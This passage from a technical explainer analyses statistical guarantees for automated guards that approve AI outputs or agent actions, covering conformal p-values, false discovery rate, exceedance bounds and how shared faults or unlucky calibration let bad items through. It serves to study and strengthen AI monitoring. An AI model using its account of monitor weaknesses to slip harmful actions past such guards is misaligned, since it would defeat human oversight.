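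The wrong share does not measure how many bad reports get out. With these numbers, the guard approves either no drafts or at least four, so a failure could release four bad reports or 150, and the wrong share would be 100% in both cases. Kluger and Owen plot the number of false discoveries alongside their proportion because a proportion of 100% may come from a single error.

### Small numbers of approvals

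Even without any common fault, the share of wrong approvals in a small batch often differs from the expected share. Suppose each approval has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In a batch of five, the wrong share can be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, but never 10%. The chance of at least one error, which puts the share at 20% or more, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table gives the same calculation for larger batches.

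| Approvals | Standard deviation of the wrong share | Batches above 10% | Batches above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.4 points | 41% | 41% |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 32% | 13% |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 38% | 12% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 44% | 1% |

A larger batch makes a big overshoot much less likely, but it doesn't make overshoots rarer overall, because with very many approvals the wrong share falls just above its average about as often as just below. Basu and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs of a procedure with a 10% target, each on 5,000 tests, a fifth of which had real effects. The wrong share was above 10% in roughly half of the runs. Tests by Huang and colleagues showed that a guard with full-set p-values usually has an average wrong share close to its target, so an operator has no reason to suspect a fault when one large batch is slightly above the target.

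This model is simplified because, in a real batch, the approvals with the lowest risk scores are less likely to be wrong than those near the cut-off. Basu and colleagues allow for this by giving each item its own probability of being a false finding. The effect on the spread is small. If 100 of the 200 approvals have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other 100 have an 18% chance, the standard deviation is 2.0 points instead of 2.1.

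The model also fixes the number of approvals in advance, whereas the Benjamini–Hochberg rule chooses it from the data. Kluger and Owen give a formula for the spread under this rule when the queue is long. If the items are independent and f is the expected wrong share, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{wrong share})\approx\frac{f}{R}-\frac{f^2}{m}.$$

The last term is f²/m in this formula and f²/R in the simple model. For 200 approvals from a queue of 400, the standard deviation is 2.2 points, so the simple model is close enough for planning. Both calculations leave out the error in the calibration set.

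### One calibration set for every batch

Chance variation in single batches evens out over a year, but an unlucky calibration set shifts every batch in the same direction for as long as the guard uses it.

In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study this effect in detecting outliers, such as fraudulent card payments. They start from a set of clean examples and flag new items that do not fit. A clean item flagged by mistake corresponds to a bad item that the guard approves, so their p-value is the bad-only p-value and their false positive rate is the miss rate.

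A guard with 99 bad calibration items might approve every item with a bad-only p-value of at most 0.1. It then approves an item if at most nine of the bad calibration items look at least as safe, which means that the item's score is below their tenth-lowest score. That tenth-lowest score is an estimate of the point below which 10% of all bad items lie. Depending on the calibration set, the estimate can be too low, so that the guard misses fewer than 10% of bad items, or too high, so that it misses more.

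The distribution of the true miss rate does not depend on the score or the kind of data, as long as there are no ties and the items are independent draws. Bates and colleagues take the result from earlier work. With n₀ bad calibration items and a threshold t,

$$\text{miss rate}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(\ell,\;n_0+1-\ell),\qquad \ell=\lfloor (n_0+1)\,t\rfloor .$$

The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here the miss rate follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The miss rate is above 15% for about 6% of calibration sets and below 5% for about 3% of them.

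Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 items are bad and that the guard approves 2,700 good ones. If its miss rate is 10%, it also approves 300 bad items, so 10% of its approvals are wrong. If an unlucky threshold raises the miss rate to 15%, it approves 450 bad items, and about 14% of its approvals are wrong. (This ignores the few extra good items that such a threshold would also let through.) With the same threshold, the next 10,000 items would give about 14% again.

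Another way to describe the effect is that a common calibration set makes the p-values of different items slightly dependent. If the calibration set happens to contain few low-scoring bad items, all bad items in the queue get smaller p-values at once. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between any two bad items is exactly 1/(n₀ + 2), here about 1%. This applies to the p-values and also to whether the guard approves the two items. For m₀ bad items, each of which the guard approves with probability t, the fraction that it approves has the variance

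$$t(1-t)\left[\frac{1}{m_0}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{m_0}\Big)\frac{1}{n_0+2}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as bad items accumulate, but the second does not.

| Bad items judged with the same 99 calibration items | Spread from chance alone | Spread with the calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
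| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

A typical morning at the hospital brings 20 bad items, and with so few the calibration error hardly matters. Once the guard has judged about as many bad items as there are in the calibration set, the calibration error is about as large as the error from chance variation in the batch. Beyond that point, the calibration error is the larger of the two.

A 1% correlation can make methods that add up evidence over a whole batch much less reliable. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's combination test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The test should give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set and both are large, the false alarm rate averages 20.5%, and for one calibration set in ten it is about 72% or more. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule's guarantee still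 holds, because the p-values tend to rise and fall together and the rule is known to remain valid under that kind of dependence. But Bates and colleagues call this guarantee relatively weak because it still averages over calibration sets.

The rule also does not correct for an unlucky calibration set. Lim shows that, given the calibration set, the p-values in the queue are independent of one another, but a bad item's chance of a p-value at or below t may be more than t. If that chance is 1.3 times t near the cut-off, the hospital's long-run share of wrong approvals can be up to about 1.3 times the target.

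We can estimate the effect for the hospital with 1,000 calibration drafts, a 5% target and 120 approvals out of 200. The cut-off for the full-set p-values is 0.05 × 120/200, or 0.03, and 29 bad calibration drafts can lie at or below it. The Beta distribution now describes the joint error rate, the probability that an incoming draft is both bad and approved, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.54 points. Since the guard approves 60% of drafts, this corresponds to a wrong share of 5% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Chance alone moves a single morning's wrong share by about 2.0 points, which is more than the calibration error. Over 250 mornings with about the same cut-off, the chance error in the yearly average falls to 0.13 points, while the calibration error stays at 0.9. About one hospital in twenty would have a long-run wrong share above 6.5% and could not detect this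 from its calibration set.

The relative error in the miss rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of bad calibration items below the cut-off, so the hospital needs four times as many labelled drafts to halve it. The error is larger at strict thresholds because fewer bad calibration items lie below them. With 1,600 bad calibration items, a miss rate that should be 10% exceeds 12% for only about 0.5% of calibration sets, while one that should be 1% exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of them.

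### Simulated practitioners

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 practitioners to measure the effect on the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Each practitioner had their own 1,000 examples to train a score and another 1,000 for calibration, then applied the rule to 100 queues of 1,000 items, a tenth of them outliers. The target for the wrong share was 10%. The average over all practitioners was within the target, but more than a tenth of them had a long-run wrong share above it. In further runs, this stopped only when the calibration set was very large.

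They repeated the experiment on seven public datasets with a target of 20%. Each simulated practitioner had a different random split of the same data, with about 1,100 to 2,000 calibration items. The table omits one dataset because the detector found practically no outliers in it. "Worst tenth" is the long-run wrong share that one practitioner in ten exceeded. The last two columns refer to adjusted p-values, explained below.

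| Dataset | Average wrong share | Worst tenth | Outliers found | Worst tenth, adjusted | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
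| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 0.6% |

The averages are at or below the target, apart from a trivial excess for Digits. The worst tenth is above the target for every dataset, by about 3 points when the detector works well and by almost 10 when it works badly. A weak detector finds little, so the rule sets a strict cut-off, and few calibration items lie below it. The set sizes and detection rates imply only about eight such items for Mammography but more than 30 for credit card fraud. That difference alone would explain most of the gap between 28.6% for Mammography and 22.8% for credit card fraud.

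Each practitioner's figure is an average over 100 queues, so single queues must have varied more than the figures in the table. The queues from real data also overlapped somewhat, because the datasets were too small to supply fresh items each time. The researchers redrew the training data along with the calibration data, so part of the variation comes from differences in the quality of the scores.

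The adjusted p-values allow for an unlucky calibration set. Bates and colleagues raise every ordinary p-value just enough that, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the chance that a bad item's adjusted p-value is at or below t is at most t, for all t at once. With 1,000 bad calibration items, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046, so in a queue of 200 with a 5% target, the guard can approve either no items or at least 19. With ordinary p-values, that minimum is four.

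In the table, the adjustment brings the worst tenth within the target, give or take 0.2 points. It loses almost no findings on Shuttle but more than three quarters of them on Digits. An operator with a good score and many bad calibration items can therefore use it with little loss, while one with a weak score would send most of the queue back to the reviewers. The adjusted version still limits only an average over queues, so a single morning's queue can exceed the target even with a lucky calibration set.

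### Items that fail together

The share of wrong approvals varies much more between batches when one cause makes many items go wrong at the same time. Suppose a guard approves 200 requests from AI agents, in ten groups of 20. The agents in each group have read the same web page, so their requests are either all harmless or all bad. Each group has a 10% chance of being bad. The expected wrong share is 10%, the same as with independent requests, but 35% of batches contain no errors and 26% have a wrong share of 20% or more. The standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points instead of 2.1, because the batch contains only ten independent cases.

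Kluger and Owen ask which kinds of correlation lead to such results. They call the Benjamini–Hochberg rule "bursty" if it usually makes no false discoveries but now and then makes a great many, with a proportion far above its own average. In their model, the noise in test i is

$$Z_i=L_i^{\mathsf T}W+\varepsilon_i .$$

W stands for a few hidden factors that affect the whole batch, and the loadings L measure how strongly test i responds to each one. The remainder ε may be correlated between neighbouring tests but not between distant ones. In a queue of X-ray drafts, W could be that morning's scanner settings, which shift the risk scores of all drafts a little, and ε could include what two scans of the same patient have in common.

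Correlation between neighbours has little effect on the wrong share in a long queue. Kluger and Owen prove that the variance of the wrong share then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, as it does for independent tests, even if the correlation is strong. With hidden factors, a longer queue brings the wrong share closer to a number that depends on W. If the scanner settings are unfavourable, that number could be far above the target, and adding more drafts would not lower it.

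The main example uses gene-expression data from 37 people, 23 of them with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A model with three hidden factors supplied the correlations among 22,283 genes. The simulation generated test results in which 90% of the genes had no real effect and ran the Benjamini–Hochberg rule 25,000 times with a 10% target. The average share of wrong approvals was below 10%, but the distribution had a long tail of runs far above it.

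Dividing all the correlations by ten made the tail much shorter. When separate blocks of 100 genes replaced the hidden factors, the wrong share was typically close to 10%, even with a correlation of 0.5 inside each block.

A simulation of 1,000 batches for each of 1,000 randomly drawn values of W measured how much of the spread came from the hidden factors. The variance between values of W was about 325 times the average variance within one value, which is a factor of 18 in standard deviations. Of two values examined more closely, one gave an average share of false discoveries almost 100 times the other's. With a third value, fewer than one run in 5,000 contained any false discovery.

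The bursts were worse when real effects were rare, which for a guard means a queue in which almost every item is bad. Kluger and Owen prove that if the number of real effects grows more slowly than the square root of m, then for some values of W the wrong share approaches 100% while the number of false discoveries keeps growing in proportion to m. On a morning when the hidden factor makes bad drafts look safe, such a guard would approve a large part of the queue, and nearly all of those approvals would be wrong. On most other mornings it would approve little or nothing, which keeps the average down. A limit on the pFDR would reduce this danger because the pFDR leaves out mornings with no approvals. It would not help with bursts in queues that contain many good items, where the guard approves something nearly every time and the pFDR and FDR are therefore nearly equal.

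These numbers do not apply directly to guards. In the gene simulations, 90% of the hypotheses were true nulls, whereas most drafts in the hospital's queue are good. The p-values came from a known normal distribution, so there was no calibration error. The reassuring result about blocks also depends on the length of the queue. The 22,283 genes form more than 200 blocks of 100, but a queue of 200 drafts would form only two. Kluger and Owen make the same point about their simulations with few tests, in which the wrong share varied widely because a block took up a large part of the batch.

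A shared fault can also undermine the bound. If the calibration drafts come from many mornings and the queue from only one, the drafts in the queue may resemble one another more than they resemble the calibration drafts. In that case, the exchangeability that the proof relies on no longer holds. The average can still stay within the target, as it does in the scanner example. Earlier simulation studies that Kluger and Owen cite found the same for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule under many kinds of correlation. But this pattern is empirical, so an operator who relies on it no longer has a proven bound.

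Kluger and Owen suggest estimating the hidden factors and removing them from the test results before applying the rule. Similarly, a guard's risk score could take the scanner's settings into account, so that a change of settings no longer shifted all the scores together. That requires somebody to have recorded the settings, and a fault nobody has thought of would still affect the whole queue.

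## Bounds that hold for the batch at hand

A guard can also limit the wrong share of the batch in front of it, if the operator accepts a small chance that the limit fails. With γ for the limit and δ for the chance of failure, the promise is

$$P(\text{wrong share}\le\gamma)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Statisticians call this control of the false discovery exceedance (FDX). In an example from Basu and colleagues, γ = 10% and δ = 5%, so the wrong share exceeds 10% in at most one batch in 20. Stated positively, as in *Multiple testing* (2026), the guarantee is a probability of at least 95% that at least 90% of the approvals are right.

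*Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) lists two special cases. With γ = 0, the guard must make no wrong approvals with probability 1 − δ, which is the strict standard that Benjamini and Hochberg wanted to relax. With δ = 50%, the limit applies to the median wrong share instead of the mean. An ordinary guard already comes close to this on large batches, because its wrong share exceeds the target only about half the time.

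An exceedance limit does not replace a limit on the average. If 90% of batches stay within 5%, the other 10% could consist entirely of wrong approvals, and the average could reach 14.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%). A very low average, however, does guarantee an exceedance limit. If the average is at most 0.5%, no more than one batch in ten can have a wrong share of 5% or more, because a larger number of such batches would push the average above 0.5%.

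The hospital could therefore keep its ordinary guard and lower the target from 5% to 0.5%, but this would make drafts much harder to approve. To approve 120 of 200 drafts with 1,000 calibration drafts, the guard would need a cut-off of 0.003 instead of 0.03. At most 2 bad calibration drafts, instead of 29, could then look as safe as the riskiest approved draft.

### Limits for every cut-off at once

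Basu and colleagues trace the exceedance criterion to a 2006 paper by Genovese and Wasserman, who tested which groups of items could consist entirely of true nulls (bad items). If the p-values in a group are too small for all its items to be bad, at least one must be good. The limit is the largest number of wrong approvals compatible with all these tests.

Goeman and Solari argued in 2011 that researchers should be free to look at the data, pick any set of results and only then calculate a limit for that set. This requires limits that hold for all sets at the same time with probability 1 − δ, so that the limit for the chosen set remains valid even after the researcher has compared different sets and their limits. Katsevich and Ramdas, in *Simultaneous high-probability bounds on the false discovery proportion* (2018), derive such limits from various ordinary FDR procedures.

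Procedures for a single γ are special cases of these simultaneous limits, according to *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019). But simultaneous limits spread their statistical power over many possible choices, so an operator who cares about only one γ loses some of that power to choices they don't need.

### Simulating the number of wrong approvals

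Song and colleagues compute simultaneous limits for conformal p-values by simulation. Someone who knew the correct label of every draft in the queue could move all good drafts, old and new, to the far end of the ranking and then rank each queue draft against the 1,000 old ones. Song and colleagues call the resulting numbers "oracle" p-values because nobody can compute them in practice.

Even so, anybody can simulate the joint distribution of the p-values. The p-values depend only on the order of the 1,200 drafts, and exchangeability makes every order equally likely. Every order is also equally likely for 1,200 random numbers between 0 and 1, so p-values computed from those numbers have exactly the same joint distribution. This is true whatever the scans show and however well the risk score works.

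With the clipped score, a bad draft's oracle p-value is the same as its ordinary full-set p-value. The number of wrong approvals at a cut-off t is therefore at most the number of oracle p-values at or below t. For cut-offs below the share of bad drafts in the calibration set, the two numbers are equal, because the good drafts all rank further back. The simulation shows how large this number can plausibly get:

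1. Draw 1,000 random numbers for the calibration set and 200 for the queue. Compute the 200 p-values, and let F(t) be the fraction of them at or below t.
2. Find the largest excess of F(t) over its average, which is t, relative to its typical spread:

$$T=\max_{0.01\le t\le 0.99}\frac{F(t)-t}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}} .$$

3. Do this 999 times and, for a 90% promise, take the 900th smallest value of T as the limit T*.
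4. Draw the envelope G(t) = t + T*√(t(1 − t)), capped at 1. Below t = 0.01, use its value at 0.01, and above 0.99, use 1.

The real queue adds one more value of T, which is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among the simulated ones. With a probability of 90%, it is therefore no larger than T*, and the real curve stays under the envelope everywhere. If R(t) is the number of approvals at cut-off t, then

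$$P\!\left(\text{wrong share at } t\ \le\ \frac{m\,G(t)}{\max(R(t),1)}\ \text{ for every } t\right)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Song and colleagues first develop the method for outlier detection, which uses bad-only p-values and needs a different argument. Only the bad items in the queue resemble the bad calibration items, and the number of bad items in the queue is unknown. The proof therefore replaces every good item with an imaginary bad one. This can only increase the number of bad items with p-values below t, and the p-values for a queue of m bad items can again be simulated.

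The replacement gives a loose limit if most items are good. The hospital's 120 approved drafts would have bad-only p-values of up to about 0.3. If all 200 drafts could be bad, about 60 would fall below that value on average, and the limit on the wrong share would be above 50%. To tighten the limit, Song and colleagues use the number of large p-values to limit how many items can be bad. In the version for approvals, the oracle p-values already cover both good and bad drafts, so the proof does not need imaginary items, but it relies on the base rate staying the same.

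The limits can be tightened further because approving three more drafts adds at most three wrong approvals. If the limit is 7 wrong approvals among the 100 safest drafts, the limit for the 103 safest can be no more than 10.

### The limit for 120 approvals

The table applies these ideas to the hospital's 120 approvals at a cut-off of 0.03. The rows for one and five cut-offs come from the exact distribution of the ranks. The last two rows are rough estimates that treat the simulated curve as approximately normal.

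| Kind of limit | Wrong approvals | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over batches | 6 | 5% |
| 90% probability, one cut-off chosen in advance | 9 | 7.5% |
| 90% probability, any of five cut-offs listed in advance | 12 | 10% |
| 90% probability, every cut-off, curved envelope | about 14 | about 11.5% |
| 90% probability, every cut-off, straight envelope | about 23 | about 19% |

The calculation allows each of the five cut-offs a 2% chance of failure, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%. The straight envelope adds the same margin to t everywhere. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain used this shape in 2024, with an even wider margin from a general inequality. Much of the margin is unnecessary at small cut-offs, where the count varies little and where a guard usually operates.

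If the Benjamini–Hochberg rule picks the cut-off from the queue's own p-values, the 7.5% limit does not apply, because the hospital did not choose 0.03 in advance. The hospital then has to use the limit that covers every cut-off. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose at a single cut-off and leave a tighter one for the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off to future work.

The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. For about one calibration set in 25, more than 4% of incoming drafts, rather than 3%, are bad and fall below the cut-off. A hospital with such a set would have more than nine wrong approvals on over a quarter of its mornings. The promise applies to one batch with a freshly drawn calibration set, so some hospitals may exceed the limit on more than one morning in ten.

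Song and colleagues tested the method on 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets, looking for pairs that bind strongly. They used 20% of the pairs to train a small neural network, 20% (about 6,000) for calibration and 60% (about 18,000) as the queue. A pair counted as good if its binding strength exceeded the 80th percentile for the same target in the training data, so roughly four in five pairs were bad. In 92 of 100 random splits, the 90% limit stayed above the true share of wrong approvals at every cut-off.

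Because random splits satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the gain in tightness matters more in practice. In the plots, the new limit is closer to the true share of wrong approvals than the earlier straight-line limit is, but Song and colleagues give no single number that summarizes the difference.

### Raising the target after seeing the results

Suppose a target of 5% yields two approvals, and the operator then raises the target to 10% to get more. The operator can't validly report 10% as the guaranteed level, because the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds only for a target fixed in advance, and this target depends on the same p-values that determine the approvals.

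All-bad queues make the error easy to calculate. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the rule approves something in 5% of these queues at a 5% target and in 10% of them at a 10% target. An operator who moves to 10% only after getting no approvals reports a level of 5% in one queue in 20 and a level of 10% in another one in 20. The wrong share is 100% each time, which is 20 times a reported level of 5% and ten times a reported level of 10%. Averaged over all queues, the ratio of the true wrong share to the reported level is

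$$0.05\times 20+0.05\times 10=1.5 .$$

With a fixed target, the average ratio would be exactly 1. If the operator starts from a tiny target and raises it in very small steps until something passes, the average ratio can grow without limit. Conformal p-values keep it bounded because they cannot get arbitrarily small. With about 100 bad calibration drafts, the average ratio is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, however the operator chooses the target. Multiplying the final target by 5.2 would therefore make the reported level valid in this sense, but the bound would be much looser.

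Song and colleagues also let a simulated analyst raise the target in steps of 5 points until at least 5% of the drug-target queue passed. The final target understated the true wrong share, while their simultaneous limit stayed above it. This is weaker evidence against adjusting the target than it seems, because the wrong share also exceeds the target in many single batches when an ordinary guard keeps the target fixed. With the simultaneous limit, however, an operator can try any number of targets and stop at any of them, provided that the reported figure is mG(t)/R(t) and not the target.

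### Post-hoc conformal selection

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, also let the operator choose after seeing the data, but they keep a guarantee on average. Their method uses a safety score a, which is high for items that look safe and nearly zero for calibration items that are known to be good. The e-value of queue item j compares its safety score with the average:

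$$E_j=\frac{a_j}{\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i+a_j\right)} .$$

The guard sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. For each possible number of approvals k, it estimates the wrong share from the k-th largest e-value:

$$\hat\alpha_k=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{m}{k\,E_{(k)}}\right\}.$$

To approve 120 of 200 drafts at an estimated 5%, the hospital would need 120 e-values of at least 33. With one bad draft in ten, the safety score of each approved draft would have to be about 3.3 times the average score of the bad calibration drafts. If too few drafts score that high, the operator can look at the estimates for 80 or 100 approvals and choose one of those instead. Any rule for choosing is allowed, including one that sets a minimum number of approvals.

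The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{true wrong share}}{\text{estimated wrong share}}\right]\le 1 .$$

The true share is the numerator, although the abstract states the ratio the other way round. The proof follows the earlier one for e-values, which showed that the wrong share is at most α/m times the sum of the terms LE. Dividing both sides by α removes α from the right-hand side, so the inequality holds for all targets at once and the operator can pick one afterwards. This does not work for Bai and Jin's e-values because their cut-off T changes with the target.

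Zhu and Simeone compared the method with three alternatives on records of student job placements and on sensor readings from the Shuttle dataset. When they simply reported the final Benjamini–Hochberg target, the average ratio was above 1. A 90% simultaneous limit kept it below 1 but was overly cautious. A method that chose the target on one half of the calibration data and applied it with the other half was also overly cautious. The new method had the average ratio closest to 1. On the Shuttle data, it also selected at least the required 10% of the queue every time.

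Part of this success depends on tuning. Zhu and Simeone raised the safety score to the power of 50 on the real data in this comparison and 3 on synthetic data. An operator would have to choose the exponent without looking at the calibration set.

The guarantee applies to the average over batches, so the share of wrong approvals in a single batch can exceed the estimate. If the estimate is 5% every morning, the theorem allows a share of 50% on one morning in ten and none on the others. Zhu and Simeone's plots include runs in which the true share exceeded the estimate. They prove that the excess vanishes as the calibration set and the queue both grow without limit, but the proof gives no bound on the excess for a queue of 200.

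The average estimate can also be too low. Suppose half of the batches have an estimate of 50% and a true share of 90%, and the other half have an estimate of 5% and a true share of 1%. The ratios of true share to estimate are 1.8 and 0.2, which average 1, so the theorem permits this. But the average true share is 45.5%, while the average estimate is only 27.5%. Zhu and Simeone describe the average estimate as an approximate upper bound on the expected wrong share, but the approximation is good only when the estimate varies little between batches.

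The procedure in Gao (2026), *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, rules out such cases. Among all batches with the same reported level, such as 50%, the average share of wrong approvals is at most that level. The procedure mixes the real p-values with artificial ones drawn at random, hides which are which, and uses the mixed pool to determine the level needed for the desired number of discoveries. It then reveals the labels, compares the real p-values with the artificial ones, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at that level. The main theorem assumes independent p-values, and an extension covers conformal ones.

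In a search for about 50 promising genes among 3,170 in breast-cancer data, with a maximum level of 50%, Gao's method found 64 at a reported level of 24%. Katsevich and Ramdas's limit allowed 28 genes at a level of 50%, while Song and colleagues' limit and two e-value methods allowed none. The comparison puts the simultaneous limits at a disadvantage, because Gao used them at 99% confidence and then converted them to guarantee the average ratio, which is not their purpose. It still shows how much an operator can lose by using a limit that holds for every cut-off when a single reported level would be enough.

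### The price in approvals

Basu and colleagues measured what is lost by imposing an exceedance limit, using simulations with 5,000 tests, of which 20% had real effects. They ran each setting 10,000 times. Their method estimates how likely each finding is to be false and accepts findings starting with the least likely, stopping before the chance that more than 5% of them are false exceeds 5%. In the table, a weak effect shifts a test result by 2 standard deviations and a strong one by 2.5.

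| Procedure | Weak effects: runs above 5% | Weak effects found | Strong effects: runs above 5% | Strong effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun–Cai, average of 5% | 48.4% | 22.6% | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, average of at most 5% | 24.2% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 46.5% |
| Lehmann–Romano, 5% limit with 95% probability | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Guo–Romano, same limit | 3.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
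| Basu and colleagues, same limit | 6.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% | 44.3% |

The Sun–Cai procedure is the best comparison for a guard with full-set p-values, because both use the whole error allowance. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule averaged only 4% here. Switching from Sun–Cai to Basu and colleagues' method loses 38% of the findings when effects are weak and 13% when they are strong. The older exceedance methods lose far more in most cases. However, Basu and colleagues' method fails slightly more often than the promised 5%, because it has to estimate the distribution of the test results from the data.

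The number of drafts the hospital can approve automatically depends heavily on the limit it sets for wrong approvals. Suppose the risk scores of good and bad drafts follow two normal curves of equal width, far enough apart that the ordinary guard approves about 114 good drafts and 6 bad ones. With a cut-off of 0.03 chosen in advance, the hospital can approve all 120 and promise, with 90% probability, that at most 7.5% of them are wrong. To promise 5% with the same probability, it has to lower the cut-off to about 0.005 and can approve only about 40 drafts, which leaves the radiologist 160 to read instead of 80. Among 40 approvals, three wrong ones are enough to break the 5% limit.

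## Guarantees for each decision

A guard that judges an agent's actions one at a time has no batch, so it cannot apply the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. Conformal methods can also give such a guard a proven limit, but on a different error rate from the one the batch rule controls. The two rates are easy to confuse because "error rate" can describe either.

### Four error rates

Suppose that two guards screen the same 1,000 items, of which 50 are bad.

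| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved items | 500 | 20 |
| Bad items among them | 10 | 10 |
| Joint error rate (out of 1,000 items) | 1% | 1% |
| Miss rate (out of 50 bad items) | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong share (out of the approved items) | 2% | 50% |

The guards have the same joint error rate (bad approvals among all items) and the same miss rate (bad approvals among the bad items), yet Guard A approves 490 good items along with its 10 bad ones, while Guard B approves as many bad items as good ones. Only the probability that an approved item is bad tells them apart. The three rates are linked by

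$$P(\text{bad and approved})=P(\text{bad})\cdot P(\text{approved}\mid\text{bad})=P(\text{approved})\cdot P(\text{bad}\mid\text{approved}).$$

This gives 5% × 20% = 50% × 2% = 1% for Guard A and 5% × 20% = 2% × 50% = 1% for Guard B. A joint error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any wrong share from about 1% to 100%, depending on how often the guard approves.

The probability that an approved item is bad also differs from the expected wrong share. Suppose a guard approves 10 items on Monday, none of them wrong, and 100 on Tuesday, 20 of them wrong. The daily wrong shares are 0% and 20%, which average 10%, but 20 of the 110 approved items, or 18%, are wrong. A 10% limit on the expected wrong share allows this because it gives a small batch the same weight as a large one. Bai and Jin note that the two quantities converge as the queue gets longer. With short queues of uneven quality, an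 operator who cares about the yearly total of approvals should also track the wrong share across all batches combined.

The fourth quantity is the risk that a particular item is bad, given its features. Guard A's 500 approvals might consist of 480 drafts for sharp scans, all good, and 20 drafts for blurred scans, of which 10 are bad. Guard B might have approved only those 20. A draft for a blurred scan then has a 50% risk of being bad whichever guard approved it, even though only 2% of Guard A's approvals are wrong. A patient with a blurred scan would want to know that 50% risk, which none of the other three rates gives.

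### A cut-off for single items

The conformal p-value already supplies a rule for single items. The chance that an item is bad and has a full-set p-value of at most t is no more than t, so a guard that approves an item whenever

$$p\le\alpha$$

has a joint error rate of at most α. Over a queue of m items, the expected number of wrong approvals is at most αm, regardless of how many items the guard approves. In the ten-item queue, with α = 10%, this rule approves six items instead of five and promises an average of at most one wrong approval per ten incoming items. If six approvals were typical, about 17% of them could be wrong.

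When the queue has only one item, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit αk/m equals α, so the rule approves the item if its p-value is at most α. The share of wrong approvals is then either 0% or 100%, and its average is the joint error rate, which is the probability that an item is both bad and approved. An operator who runs the batch procedure separately on each agent action and reports a false discovery rate of 5% is formally correct. But the figure means that at most 5% of all proposed actions are bad and approved, while most readers would take it to mean that at most 5% of approved actions are bad.

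Another route leads to the same cut-off. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a general method for tuning a system's setting until its expected loss is below a target. The loss can be any bounded quantity that only moves in one direction as the setting changes. For a guard, the setting is the highest risk score λ that it still approves, and the loss is 1 if it approves a bad item and 0 otherwise. The method picks the largest λ for which

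$$\frac{1+\#\{\text{bad calibration items with } s_i\le\lambda\}}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

With 1,000 calibration items and a 1% target, the left side stays within the target as long as no more than nine bad calibration items score at or below λ. The left side is also the p-value of a new item whose risk score is λ. A new item's score is therefore within the cut-off exactly when its p-value is at most α. Bai and Jin show this equivalence for their procedure, which includes the p-value rule as a special case.

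The guard can compute λ once and then decide each item as it arrives, without information about the others. This makes the rule suitable for agents, but the cut-off cannot adjust to how many items the guard approves. The hospital's ordinary guard approved 60% of its drafts, so it needed a joint error rate of 3% to keep the wrong share at 5%. An operator who expects the same approval rate could set the cut-off for a joint error rate of 3% in advance. If the drafts later get harder and only 20% pass, that 3% allows a wrong share of 15%.

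As with the batch bound, a guard that approves everything also meets a 1% limit when only 1% of proposed actions are harmful.

### Total harm and harm per approval

Bai and Jin build a common framework for limits on the joint error rate and on the wrong share. They write ψ for the decision, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a deferral, and L for the harm that the item would do if approved, on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the marginal deployment risk (MDR), the total deployment risk (TDR) and the selective deployment risk (SDR) as

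$$\mathrm{MDR}=\mathbb{E}[L\psi],\qquad \mathrm{TDR}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{m}L_j\psi_j\Big],\qquad \mathrm{SDR}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sum_j L_j\psi_j}{\max(1,\sum_j\psi_j)}\right].$$

If every item is either good or bad, the MDR is the joint error rate, the TDR is the expected number of wrong approvals, and the SDR is the expected wrong share. A limit of α on the MDR implies a limit of αm on the TDR.

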